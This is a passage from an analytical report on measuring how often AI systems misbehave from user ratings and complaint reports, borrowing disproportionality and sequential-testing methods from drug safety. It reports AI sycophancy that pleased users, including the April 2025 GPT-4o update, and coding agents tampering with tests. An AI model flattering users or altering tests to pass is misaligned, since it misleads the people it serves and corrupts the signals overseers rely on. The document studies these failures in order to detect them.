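The abstract gives the raw mean's error as 25 to 43 points, but the lower figure seems to be missing a decimal point. The error matters because the raw mean was much more accurate than the informed model when there was no selection on quality. The informed model's priors allowed for a difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users that did not exist in that case, and correcting for it made the estimate worse.

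### Why weak priors fail

Two counts per topic cannot determine both the topic's quality and the two rating probabilities. The basic model removes one unknown by setting the two probabilities equal, which turns it into post-stratification with some smoothing. The model with shared rates has enough data because it estimates only two rating probabilities for all 18 topics. But rating habits in the simulation varied from topic to topic, and this mismatch distorted the model's estimates of quality.

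The model with topic-specific rates describes the simulated users correctly but still did worse than most. Too many combinations of parameter values fitted the counts, and its weak priors were the same for satisfied and dissatisfied users, so they gave no extra weight to combinations in which dissatisfied users respond more. Its 95% interval ran from 14% to 53% and did not include the true figure.

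One outside fact can be enough to estimate the true rate of bad uses. In the earlier context, with 20 thumbs-down and 8 thumbs-up per 1,000 uses, the ratings fitted a true rate of either 20% or 71%. If the developer knows that users rate 1% of good uses, the 8 thumbs-up represent 800 good uses, so 20% of uses were bad. This estimate is only as reliable as the 1% figure. If users actually rate 2% of good uses, there were only 400 good uses and 60% of uses were bad.

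Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a shortcut for finding such facts without checking answers. The developer assumes that about half of all answers are good. Doubling the thumbs-up per use then gives the probability that a user rates a good answer, and dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up gives the ratio of dissatisfied users' probability of rating to that of satisfied users. They argue that wide priors allow for the error in this guess. But the two results imply that half the answers are good whatever the ratings were, so the shortcut pulls the estimate for a very good or very bad system towards 50%. The true figure in their simulation, 62.5%, was fairly close to 50%.

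They also recommend setting the priors once, from past data, and keeping them when the model changes, which is more useful for comparing versions. If rating habits stay the same, a fall in the estimate from one version to the next can reflect worse answers even if both estimates are wrong. Comparing products with different users is harder because each product needs its own information about how its users rate.

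In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood developed a correction for online trading, where both partners can report on the same transaction. Most conversations with an AI system have only one human participant, so they provide no second report to compare.

The test also favoured the informed model in other ways. Its prior of 7% was exactly the average rate at which satisfied users responded in the simulation. Users rated 16.7% of the answers, several times the share in most real products. Over 50 repetitions, the model's 95% interval always contained the true figure, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide. A developer could not use intervals that wide to distinguish a product with 60% good answers from one with 75%.

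The simulation also treats GPT-4's scores as the truth, although model judges are known to favour long answers and their own style. The informed model leaves out the possibility that real users may respond more to serious failures than to minor ones. Most importantly, the simulated users always recognised bad answers, which real users sometimes like.

### When bad answers get good ratings

The clearest evidence of this is Sharma and colleagues' finding that potentially harmful Claude conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up. They analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The pattern held across topics and for each type of risk, whether the conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

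When conversations contained signs that harm had actually occurred, users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, and often regretted it, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more than average. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and gets a bad reaction has a reason to change their mind about the advice, but someone with a false belief may never find out that it is wrong. These results are limited because the ratings cover whole conversations, so a user may have liked something else, and because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

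When misbehaviour pleases users, thumbs-down can become rarer as behaviour gets worse. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of flattering conversations and 2% of all others. If the share of flattering conversations rises from 10% to 50%, thumbs-down fall from 19 to 15 per 1,000 conversations.

None of the three corrections can fix this, because they deal with missing ratings and here the ratings themselves are wrong. Even if every user rated every conversation, the total would show how many people were displeased, not how often the system misbehaved. A correction can also make the estimate less accurate. Suppose an assistant misleads people in 40% of conversations and gets 10 thumbs-down and 30 thumbs-up per 1,000 conversations. The raw share of thumbs-down is 25%. A developer who assumes that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate would lower the estimate to about 12%, further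 from the true 40%.

OpenAI made a related mistake in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. It had also tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and began withdrawing it within days.

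OpenAI believes that user ratings probably made ChatGPT's flattery worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The trial is stronger evidence because it gave two versions to comparable users, which removes most differences in who responds. The flattering version still did well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

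Changes in who rates, and why, also make trends hard to interpret. The share of rated Claude conversations with potential for such harm rose over the period, particularly from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues checked whether a shift to riskier topics explained the rise, much as post-stratification would. Users had shifted to riskier topics, but the share rose within those topics too. This check does not rule out changes among the people who rate. Anthropic suggests that better models may attract fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the ratings. For example, if 1,000 ratings include 50 of potentially harmful conversations and 400 of basic failures, halving the failure ratings raises the potentially harmful share from 5% to 6.25% with no change in harmful behaviour.

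### What users notice and model judges miss

A developer could avoid missing ratings by having a language model score every conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that this would lose information that only users have. They studied written objections within conversations, such as a user pointing out an error, rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They took 1,000 examples from public collections of real chats, selecting those in which the objection seemed relevant to anyone asking the same question. They then had a larger and a smaller language model revise each answer, once with the user's objection and once without.

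| Model revising the answer | Fixed without the objection | Fixed with it | Judge preferred the fixed answer when only the objection led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers 215 answers for the larger model and 274 for the smaller. For each answer, one revision addressed the user's objection and the other did not, yet a strong model judge often chose the wrong one.

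The figures from real chats are somewhat unreliable, because a language model also decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). It looked for a response to the objection, which favours revisions written with the objection in view. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, so they knew what a correct revision had to change. Agreement with the human check was much better there, at 0.81. Where the larger model had needed feedback to remove the error, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time.

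The judge seems to have struggled with the same errors that the larger model could not find alone, and to have been swayed by improvements in style. This is a reason to keep users' reactions even when they are a poor measure of how often a system misbehaves. In part of the experiment with planted errors, the models were told only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. Even that feedback increased the share of errors that were fixed, by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

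## Comparing types of complaint within the same channel

Complaints record almost none of the uses that went well, so there is little to compare the bad ones with. Drug-safety agencies have the same problem. They receive millions of reports about people who fell ill after taking a drug, but usually don't know how many people took it without trouble. Their standard method is disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether one kind of event is over-represented among the reports on one product. If liver injury makes up 20% of the reports on a new painkiller but 2% of the reports on other drugs, the agency investigates the painkiller.

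*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that databases of reported side effects cover only people who took some drug. Analysts therefore use the reports on other drugs to estimate how common an event would normally be. For AI systems, contexts would replace drugs, and types of misbehaviour would replace side effects.

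### The two-by-two table

Suppose the coding tool and the companion app share a complaint form, and each complaint concerns either a false statement or flattery. Both products again have a million uses a month. In each, the system makes a false statement in 1% of uses and flatters the user in 0.2%. Coding users report 2% of the incidents of each type, and companion users report 0.5%.

| | Flattery | False statements |
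|---|---|---|
| Companion app | A = 10 | B = 50 |
| Coding tool | C = 40 | D = 200 |

In drug safety, the second column usually holds all other events and the second row all other drugs. The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

**reporting odds ratio = (A / B) / (C / D)**

The ratio here is (10/50) / (40/200) = 1. The coding tool has four times as many complaints, but flattery makes up the same share of the complaints about each product.

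*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of severe muscle breakdown, gives the usual confidence interval, where ln is the natural logarithm and exp reverses it:

**95% interval = exp( ln(reporting odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D) )**

In the example, the interval runs from 0.5 to 2.1, so 300 complaints are too few to rule out a twofold difference in either direction. The smallest count contributes most of the uncertainty. Analysts often call a result a signal if the lower limit is above 1 and A is at least 3. The muscle study was stricter and required more than 100 reports.

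The proportional reporting ratio compares shares instead of odds, as in *Disproportionality Analysis of Adverse Events Associated with IL-1 Inhibitors*:

**proportional reporting ratio = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]**

This is also 1 in the example, because flattery makes up a sixth of the complaints about each product. The two measures are close when the event of interest makes up a small share of all reports.

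### When reporting habits cancel

Let p_cj be the true rate of misbehaviour type j in context c, and r_cj the probability that a user there reports it. With n_c uses and no false reports, the expected number of complaints is n_c × p_cj × r_cj. Call the companion app context 1 and the coding tool context 2, and write F for flattery and S for false statements. Putting the expected counts into the formula gives

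**reporting odds ratio = [(p_1F / p_1S) / (p_2F / p_2S)] × [(r_1F / r_1S) / (r_2F / r_2S)]**

The numbers of uses, n_1 and n_2, cancel, so the analyst does not need them. The first bracket is the true odds ratio, which here compares two types of misbehaviour instead of bad and good uses. The second bracket is the interaction between context and behaviour in reporting. It measures whether users' readiness to report flattery, relative to false statements, differs between the two products.

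Suppose each reporting probability is a context factor multiplied by a behaviour factor, r_cj = g_c × h_j. Then r_1F / r_1S and r_2F / r_2S both equal h_F / h_S, so the second bracket is 1. The result is not distorted even if coding users complain ten times as readily as companion users and everyone reports false statements five times as readily as flattery.

Only the context factor cancels in the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose there are 8,000 flattering replies in the companion app and 2,000 in the coding tool, with 10,000 false statements in each. The true odds ratio is 4, and the true ratio of flattery's shares is 2.7. If users everywhere report flattery a tenth as readily as false statements, the reporting odds ratio is still 4, but the proportional reporting ratio is 3.8 instead of 2.7.

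The identifying assumption is that reporting splits into two factors, which cannot be tested with the four counts. As with ratings, differences in finding and completing the form probably cancel out, but differences in noticing and objecting may not. For example, programmers may quickly notice a false statement that causes an error message but take longer to notice praise for a poor design.

Suppose coding users therefore report only 0.5% of flattery, while still reporting 2% of false statements. Their complaints about flattery fall from 40 to 10, and the reporting odds ratio becomes (10/50) / (10/200) = 4, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.1. By the usual rule this is a signal that the companion app has a problem with flattery, although the system flatters people equally often in both products. The ratio is 4 entirely because coding users report false statements four times as readily as flattery.

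Interaction can also hide a real difference. Suppose flattery is four times as common in the companion app, but its users enjoy it and are a quarter as likely to report it as other problems. The app still receives 10 complaints about flattery, and if coding users now report both types equally, the ratio is 1. News coverage of flattery in one product could instead inflate its flattery complaints through stimulated reporting.

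Analysts can make the assumption more plausible by comparing behaviours that users find about equally hard to notice, such as flattery with overconfident advice rather than with broken code. They should also keep to one channel, since people on different sites report different things.

### What the ratio leaves out

The next table assumes that the reporting habits do cancel out. Only the companion app's behaviour changes from row to row, and the coding tool always has 200 complaints about false statements and 40 about flattery.

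| Companion app's behaviour, compared with the coding tool | False-statement complaints | Flattery complaints | Reporting odds ratio for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rates | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Both types twice as common | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Only flattery twice as common | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| False statements half as common | 25 | 10 | 2 |

In the second row, the app commits each type of misbehaviour twice as often, but the ratio stays the same. Adding more types of complaint would not help if they all doubled too, because the method can detect differences only in the mix of misbehaviour, not in the amount.

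The last two rows have the same ratio, but the app is worse than the coding tool in one and better in the other. A developer who halves the number of false statements could therefore make flattery look like a problem. Ten mistaken complaints about flattery could do the same, by turning the first row into the third.

The choice of comparison products also affects how bad a product looks. Tan and colleagues note that many zeros in drug tables are "structural", meaning that the combination of drug and reaction cannot occur, as with a pill and a reaction at an injection site. Likewise, a companion app with no access to files cannot delete a folder. Including such apps in the comparison group lowers the normal share of complaints about deleted files and makes every agent that handles files look worse.

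### Small counts and shrinkage

Many methods compare the observed number of reports with an expected number, which is the number of reports about the product times the number about the event, divided by the total number of reports. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) notes that one report where 0.001 was expected gives the same ratio, 1,000, as 100 reports where 0.1 was expected. The single report could easily be a fluke or a typing error.

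Bayesian methods deal with this by shrinkage. They assume at first that most ratios are near 1, and move away from that only as far as the number of reports justifies. A simple version adds 1 to both the observed and the expected count. The single report then has a ratio of about 2, while the 100 reports have a ratio of about 92.

The FDA's main method, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, also pulls ratios towards 1, as Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) explain in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. It uses the whole table of drugs and events to set the strength of that pull. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre uses a Bayesian method whose result, the information component, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, so a value of 1 means twice as many reports as expected.

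Analysts need some restraint of this kind when they search a large table. Twenty AI products and 50 types of complaint make 1,000 pairs. Even if no product differed from the others, the 95% interval would lie wholly above 1 for about 25 of them.

Shrinkage protects against chance but doesn't correct for reporting bias. When coding users seldom reported flattery, the companion app had 10 flattery complaints compared with an expected 4.4, a ratio of 2.25. Adding 1 to both the observed and expected counts reduces this to 2.0. With ten times as many complaints and the same reporting habits, the shrunken ratio would be 2.2, so more data would restore the false signal.

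### How one complaint hides another

A large number of reports about one problem can hide another, an effect that drug-safety researchers call masking. Suppose flattery really is twice as common in the companion app, as in the third row of the last table. A newspaper then reports that the app stores private conversations, and 450 users complain about privacy. If the analyst compares flattery with all other complaints, the ratio falls from 2 to (20/500) / (40/200) = 0.2. Flattery now seems unusually rare in the app, although the number of complaints about it has not changed. Leaving out the privacy complaints restores the ratio of 2.

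A flood of complaints about another product can also distort the comparison: if a rival chatbot attracts thousands of complaints about flattery, the normal share of such complaints rises and every other product looks better. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured an extreme case in FDA reports on bone death outside the jaw. Its negative controls were 34 drugs that should have no link to the condition. Without bias, their reporting odds ratios would centre on 1, but the median was 0.16.

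| Reports left in the analysis | Median ratio of the 34 control drugs |
|---|---|
| All | 0.16 |
| Without certain bone-loss drugs and an HIV drug involved in lawsuits | 0.38 |
| Also without glucocorticoids (anti-inflammatory steroids) | 0.44 |

The first group removed made up 58% of all cases of the condition. The three kinds of drug account for roughly half of the distortion on a logarithmic scale. The study attributes the rest to other drugs associated with the condition, but 88% of the controls were still below 1 at the end.

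Masking on this scale seems to be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Collections of AI complaints are much smaller, though, and a few products may dominate them. Analysts can check for masking by changing the comparison group. In the ADHD study, methylphenidate made up 51% of the reports in the comparison group, so the researchers repeated the analysis against reports on all medicines taken by children. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, which suggests that its large share of the original comparison group had not hidden one.

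Negative controls can also be used to correct for reporting bias. For each drug, *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* averaged the logarithms of the reporting odds ratios for 18 events the drug should not cause. It treated this average as the drug's reporting bias, subtracted it from the drug's other results, and widened the intervals to reflect how much the controls varied.

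For the two AI products, the controls might be complaints about server failures that affected both equally. If the companion app's ratios for such complaints averaged 2, calibration would reduce its ratio for flattery from 4 to 2. But this assumes that the bias for flattery resembles the bias for server failures, which everyone notices at once. Controls as subtle as flattery would give a better correction, but it is hard to think of subtle misbehaviours that two products are known to share equally.

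### Tests on known drug reactions

Researchers can test these methods on drugs whose side effects are already established. Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, using 165 drug-reaction pairs in which the drug causes the reaction and 234 in which it does not. The reactions were heart attack, bleeding in the upper gut, and acute liver or kidney injury. The reports came from the World Health Organization's database, which held more than 21 million.

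They calculated reporting odds ratios in seven ways, four of which appear here.

| Reports or comparison used | True reactions missed, of 165 | False pairs flagged, of 234 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | 59 | 17 |
| Comparison only with drugs in the same therapeutic area | 86 | 39 |
| Only the first five years after approval | 99 | 8 |
| Also reports in which the patient merely took the drug | 40 | 88 |

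The basic analysis detected about 64% of the true reactions and wrongly flagged 7% of the false pairs. A Bayesian method did almost the same, missing 60 true reactions and wrongly flagging 16 false pairs, so shrinkage made little difference in a database this large. Comparing similar drugs made both kinds of error more common, possibly because drugs for the same illness often share side effects. If so, comparing companion apps only with one another could cause similar errors.

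The five-year analysis resembles the situation of AI products, since nearly all of them are young. It produced no ratio for 52% of the pairs, mostly because they had too few reports, and it missed 60% of the true reactions.

Nearly 60% of all pairs were signals in some analyses but not in others. Only 37 of the 165 true reactions were flagged in all seven analyses. The number of analyses that flagged a pair helped separate true reactions, with a median of five, from false pairs, with a median of zero. Khouri and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and publish several analyses, since anyone free to pick one afterwards can often get the result they want.

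Real searches are harder than this test, in which 41% of the pairs were true reactions. If only 1% of 10,000 pairs were true reactions and the error rates stayed the same, the basic analysis would flag 64 true reactions and about 720 false ones. Only one signal in twelve would be true, and investigators would have to read the reports behind each signal to tell which.

Established reactions may also be easy to detect because doctors know to report them. Harpaz and colleagues reduced this problem by using 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013 and 75 drug-reaction pairs that did not appear on the labels. They ran the FDA's method on the reports available at earlier dates and measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

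| Reports available up to | AUC |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2013 | 0.81 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 |
| End of 2007 | 0.70 |

The method therefore gave some warning about five years ahead, but with many errors. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the FDA bases label changes partly on the same kind of reports. Both studies test whether a high ratio helps to identify a real reaction. They are not evidence that a drug with a ratio of 4 is more dangerous than one with a ratio of 2.

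AI researchers would need their own reference set of contexts in which behaviour is known to differ or to be the same. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 could be one positive case. If the method works, complaints about flattery should have become over-represented after the release, ideally before the press reported the problem.

### Conclusions that the method does not support

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* criticises a growing number of drug studies for "spin", which means using the results to infer that a drug caused a reaction, to calculate how often the reaction occurs, or to rank drugs by risk. All three would also be mistakes in the AI example. A ratio of 4 does not establish that something in the companion app causes flattery, since the ratio could come entirely from coding users' reporting habits.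 It also does not show what share of the app's replies are flattering. And an app with a ratio of 4 may flatter people less often than one with a ratio of 1, if the second app misbehaves more in every way.

Concern about such studies led to the READUS-PV guideline of 2024. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on 14 items that researchers should consider when they write up an analysis, plus four for the abstract. The guideline covers how to report an analysis, not how to conduct one. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives. A checklist can make the analyst's choices visible, but it cannot remove reporting bias.

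Some of those choices affect many records. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, which followed the guideline, removed about 3.4 million duplicates from 21.6 million FDA records. Analysts of AI misbehaviour reports would also need to remove duplicates whenever many people post about one viral case.

### Prospects for AI complaints

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of general AI incident reports or user complaints. Reports on AI medical devices may be an exception, since device regulators already collect adverse event reports. Mengesha and colleagues also borrow from epidemiology, but they estimate trends in harm and in use separately and compare the two. Their approach can detect when every kind of harm rises at once, which disproportionality analysis cannot. However, it needs an estimate of use,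 and they decline to give a figure when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

Entries in news-based incident databases cover very different numbers of cases, which would also distort a two-by-two table. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. They judged that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

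Complaints about coding agents are more promising, since the same developers often use several agents and probably notice similar things in each. The reports gathered by Reward Hacking in the Wild are already categorised, and about 43 concern test tampering. If these were split evenly between two agents with equal totals, the ratio would be 1 with an interval from 0.55 to 1.8, so only a fairly large difference would be detectable. Common complaints such as overeagerness would allow much finer comparisons.

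A developer with its own complaint form could do better by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and comparing their complaints. Both groups would start out with the same reporting habits, and the developer would know how many people used each version. The groups' reporting habits could still diverge if one version's mistakes were harder to notice.

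## Comparing the mix of reports with the mix of use

Disproportionality analysis compares complaints only with other complaints, so it misses a product that misbehaves more in every way. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that can detect such a product because it also uses information about who or what the reports could have come from. For example, if young men make up 5% of the people who received a vaccine but 30% of those who report a side effect, either the vaccine harms them more often or they report more readily.

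Dai and colleagues wanted to find groups of people whom a system harms more than it harms others. The same mathematics works for contexts, such as two AI products, but this use extends their work and makes one of its assumptions harder to defend.

### From shares to relative risk

Let P(c) be context c's share of all uses, and P(c | R = 1) its share of all reports. The ratio of the two is

**β = P(c | R = 1) / P(c)**

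A β of 2 means that the context's share of reports is twice its share of use. β also equals the context's reported rate divided by the reported rate for all contexts combined. The analyst therefore needs to know each context's share of use, but not the total number of uses.

What β says about behaviour depends on the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports per misbehaviour:

**q_c = P(R = 1 | c) / p_c**

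Without false reports, q_c equals the reporting probability r_c. False reports raise q_c above r_c. Let p and q be the true rate and the report-to-incidence ratio for all contexts combined. The relative risk of context c is p_c / p, its true rate divided by the overall true rate.

Dai and colleagues prove that if q_c is at most k times q (they write b for k), the relative risk is at least β / k. The proof starts by writing out the assumption:

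P(R = 1 | c) / p_c ≤ k × P(R = 1) / p

Rearranging gives

p_c / p ≥ (1/k) × P(R = 1 | c) / P(R = 1)

By Bayes' rule, P(R = 1 | c) / P(R = 1) equals P(c | R = 1) / P(c), which is β. Therefore

**p_c / p ≥ β / k**

In the paper's example, a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and no group's report-to-incidence ratio exceeds the average by more than 25%. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If the report-to-incidence ratio could be as high as twice the average, the bound would fall to 1.75 / 2 = 0.875, which is too low to show that the group suffers more harm than average.

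### The coding tool and the companion app

In the running example, the coding tool and the companion app have a million uses each and the same true rate of 1%. The coding tool has 50% of the use and 200 of the 250 reports, or 80%, so its β is 80 / 50 = 1.6. Coding users report 2% of the coding tool's misbehaviours, and users of both products together report 250 of 20,000, or 1.25%, so the true k is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The bound is then 1.6 / 1.6 = 1, which is correct because the two products have the same true rate.

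An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probabilities might borrow the paper's k of 1.25. This would give a bound of 1.6 / 1.25 = 1.28, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system misbehaves at least 28% more often than average when it writes code. Although the arithmetic is valid, the analyst couldn't tell from the reports or the usage shares that the assumed k is wrong.

It is easy to choose too low a k, because k compares a context with an average that includes the context itself. Coding users report misbehaviour four times as readily as companion users, yet k is only 1.6. If two products have equal use and equal true rates of misbehaviour, k cannot exceed 2, however much their users' reporting habits differ.

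The right k also depends on the true rates, which the analyst is trying to learn. If the companion app's true rate is 4% and reporting habits stay the same, each product gets 200 reports and β is 1 for both. The average reporting probability falls to 400 / 50,000 = 0.8%, because most misbehaviours now occur in the app, and the coding tool's k rises to 2.5. With only two contexts, it is simpler to divide one β by the other. In the original example, this gives 1.6 / 0.4 = 4, which is the ratio of the reported rates. The analyst can then ask whether coding users might be four times as likely to report misbehaviour as app users.

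### From shares to a true rate

The paper's other result gives a lower bound on the true rate itself, in exchange for stronger assumptions. Let T be the context's reporting probability r_c divided by the reported rate of all uses, and let F be its false-report probability f_c divided by the same number. If T is greater than F, then

**p_c ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)**

where β is the smallest ratio that the test has established. This is the earlier formula for correcting a reported rate, with every term divided by the overall reported rate.

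In an example from Dai and colleagues, a group with β = 1.5 files false reports at the population's average reporting rate (F = 1) and true reports at twice that rate (T = 2), so at least half of its members must have been harmed. But a T of 2 would be unusually low for most AI products. When misbehaviour is rare, most uses give nobody a reason to complain, so people who encounter it report far more often than the average user. In the running example, the overall reporting rate is 250 in two million, or 0.0125%, so the coding users' true-report rate of 2% gives a T of 160. With no false reports, the formula correctly gives 1.6 / 160 = 1%, whereas a T of 2 would give 80%.

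F alone is enough for a weaker conclusion. If false reports by themselves could raise a context's β to at most 2, then a β above 2 means at least some of that context's reports are true.

### Testing reports as they arrive

Reports arrive one at a time, and the people collecting them want to raise an alarm early. Running an ordinary significance test after each report causes too many false alarms, because every test is another chance for random variation to look significant. With a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, an analyst who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and more checks raise that chance further.

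A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks the data. Dai and colleagues choose a threshold β* and use two kinds of test to check, for every group at once, whether its β exceeds β*. To allow for the number of groups, they divide the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among them.

The sequential Z-test counts a group's reports. After t reports in total, it raises an alarm if the count reaches

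**t × β\* × P(c) + ½ × √(2.07 × t × ln(G × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))**

Here G is the number of groups and α is the permitted chance of any false alarm. The first term is the number of reports the group would have if its β were β*, and the rest is a margin for random variation. Suppose an analyst tests the coding tool with β* = 1.25 and α = 10%. After 125 reports, the first term is 78 and the margin is 22, so 100 coding reports would trigger the alarm. Since 80% of reports concern the coding tool, this would happen at about that point, halfway through the month. The alarm would correctly indicate that coding is over-represented among the reports, even though the system behaves equally well in both products.

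An approximate version of the Z-test replaces ½ with √(β\* P(c) (1 − β\* P(c))), which is smaller for small groups. It raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, so Dai and colleagues applied it only after a minimum number had come in.

The betting-style test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above the threshold, which is 62.5% in the same example. With a moderate stake, each coding report multiplies the money by 1.19 and each companion report multiplies it by 0.69. If coding's share is 62.5% or less, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20, which would raise a false alarm, is at most 1 in 20. Testing both products this way keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. If coding's true share is 80%, the money typically reaches $20 after about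 48 reports. The paper's version adjusts the stake as reports come in.

If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, both kinds of test tend to detect the larger group first. Both tests also treat reports as independent draws, which is wrong when one news story prompts many users to report the same problem. An alarm may then come too soon.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Doctors now know that the vaccines raise this risk mainly in young men. The reports came from a national database that takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They compared 29 groups defined by age, sex or both. They had official vaccination figures by age and by sex but not by both together, so they estimated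 the share of vaccinated people who were, for example, men aged 18 to 29 by multiplying the share who were men by the share who were aged 18 to 29.

The table shows how many reports each test needed to raise an alarm at α = 10%, with the reports taken in the order they arrived, and the date of the alarm.

| Test | Threshold β* | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
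| | 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 302 (15 May) |
| | 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 324 (18 May) |
| Z-test | 2.0 | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| | 2.5 | 74 (31 March) | 546 (1 June) |
| | 3.0 | 111 (20 April) | 612 (6 June) |
| Betting-style test | 2.0 | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| | 2.5 | 69 (28 March) | 259 (11 May) |
| | 3.0 | 80 (5 April) | 302 (15 May) |

The alarms for the younger group came later partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders and used a threshold of 2, the approximate Z-test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in every order, the betting-style test in about 80 orders, and the Z-test in about 20.

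These dates are early compared with one of the studies that established the pattern, which used reports up to August 2021 and appeared in 2022. But the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case reports from early 2021 would have drawn attention to it, which is plausible, though perhaps not by 22 February.

The researchers chose a threshold of 2 by assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. Strictly, then, an alarm means only that some of the young men's reports were true. To conclude that young men were at higher risk than average, one must also assume that k is below β, which is easier to accept at a threshold of 3 than at 2.

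### Mortgage refusals

To see how the tests perform when many reports are unfounded, which the vaccine data cannot show, Dai and colleagues used 2019 records from three of the largest US mortgage lenders, covering about 183,000 applicants. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in that year's loan decisions. The researchers defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them under three models of who reports a refusal.

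| Applicant's finances | Reports track harm | Everyone refused reports | Reports run against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Manageable | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Unmanageable | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Struggling | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| **Largest true k of any group** | **1.4** | **2.3** | **2.7** |

They defined 115 groups by sex, race and age, and ran each test on 100 random orders of the reports. The next table shows how many reports the betting-style test went through on average before its first alarm and, in brackets, the average true relative risk of the group it flagged.

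| Threshold β* | Reports track harm | Everyone refused reports | Reports run against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

A modest rise in the threshold makes the test much slower. When reports reflected harm less closely, the alarm came sooner, and the groups the test identified were generally somewhat less severely affected. The ordinary Z-test was slower still. With a threshold of 1.8 and reports that tracked harm, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. The approximate version was the fastest but less reliable. In one case, the groups it identified had an average relative risk of only 1.05, though this may be a misprint, since the averages at neighbouring thresholds were 1.47 and 1.58.

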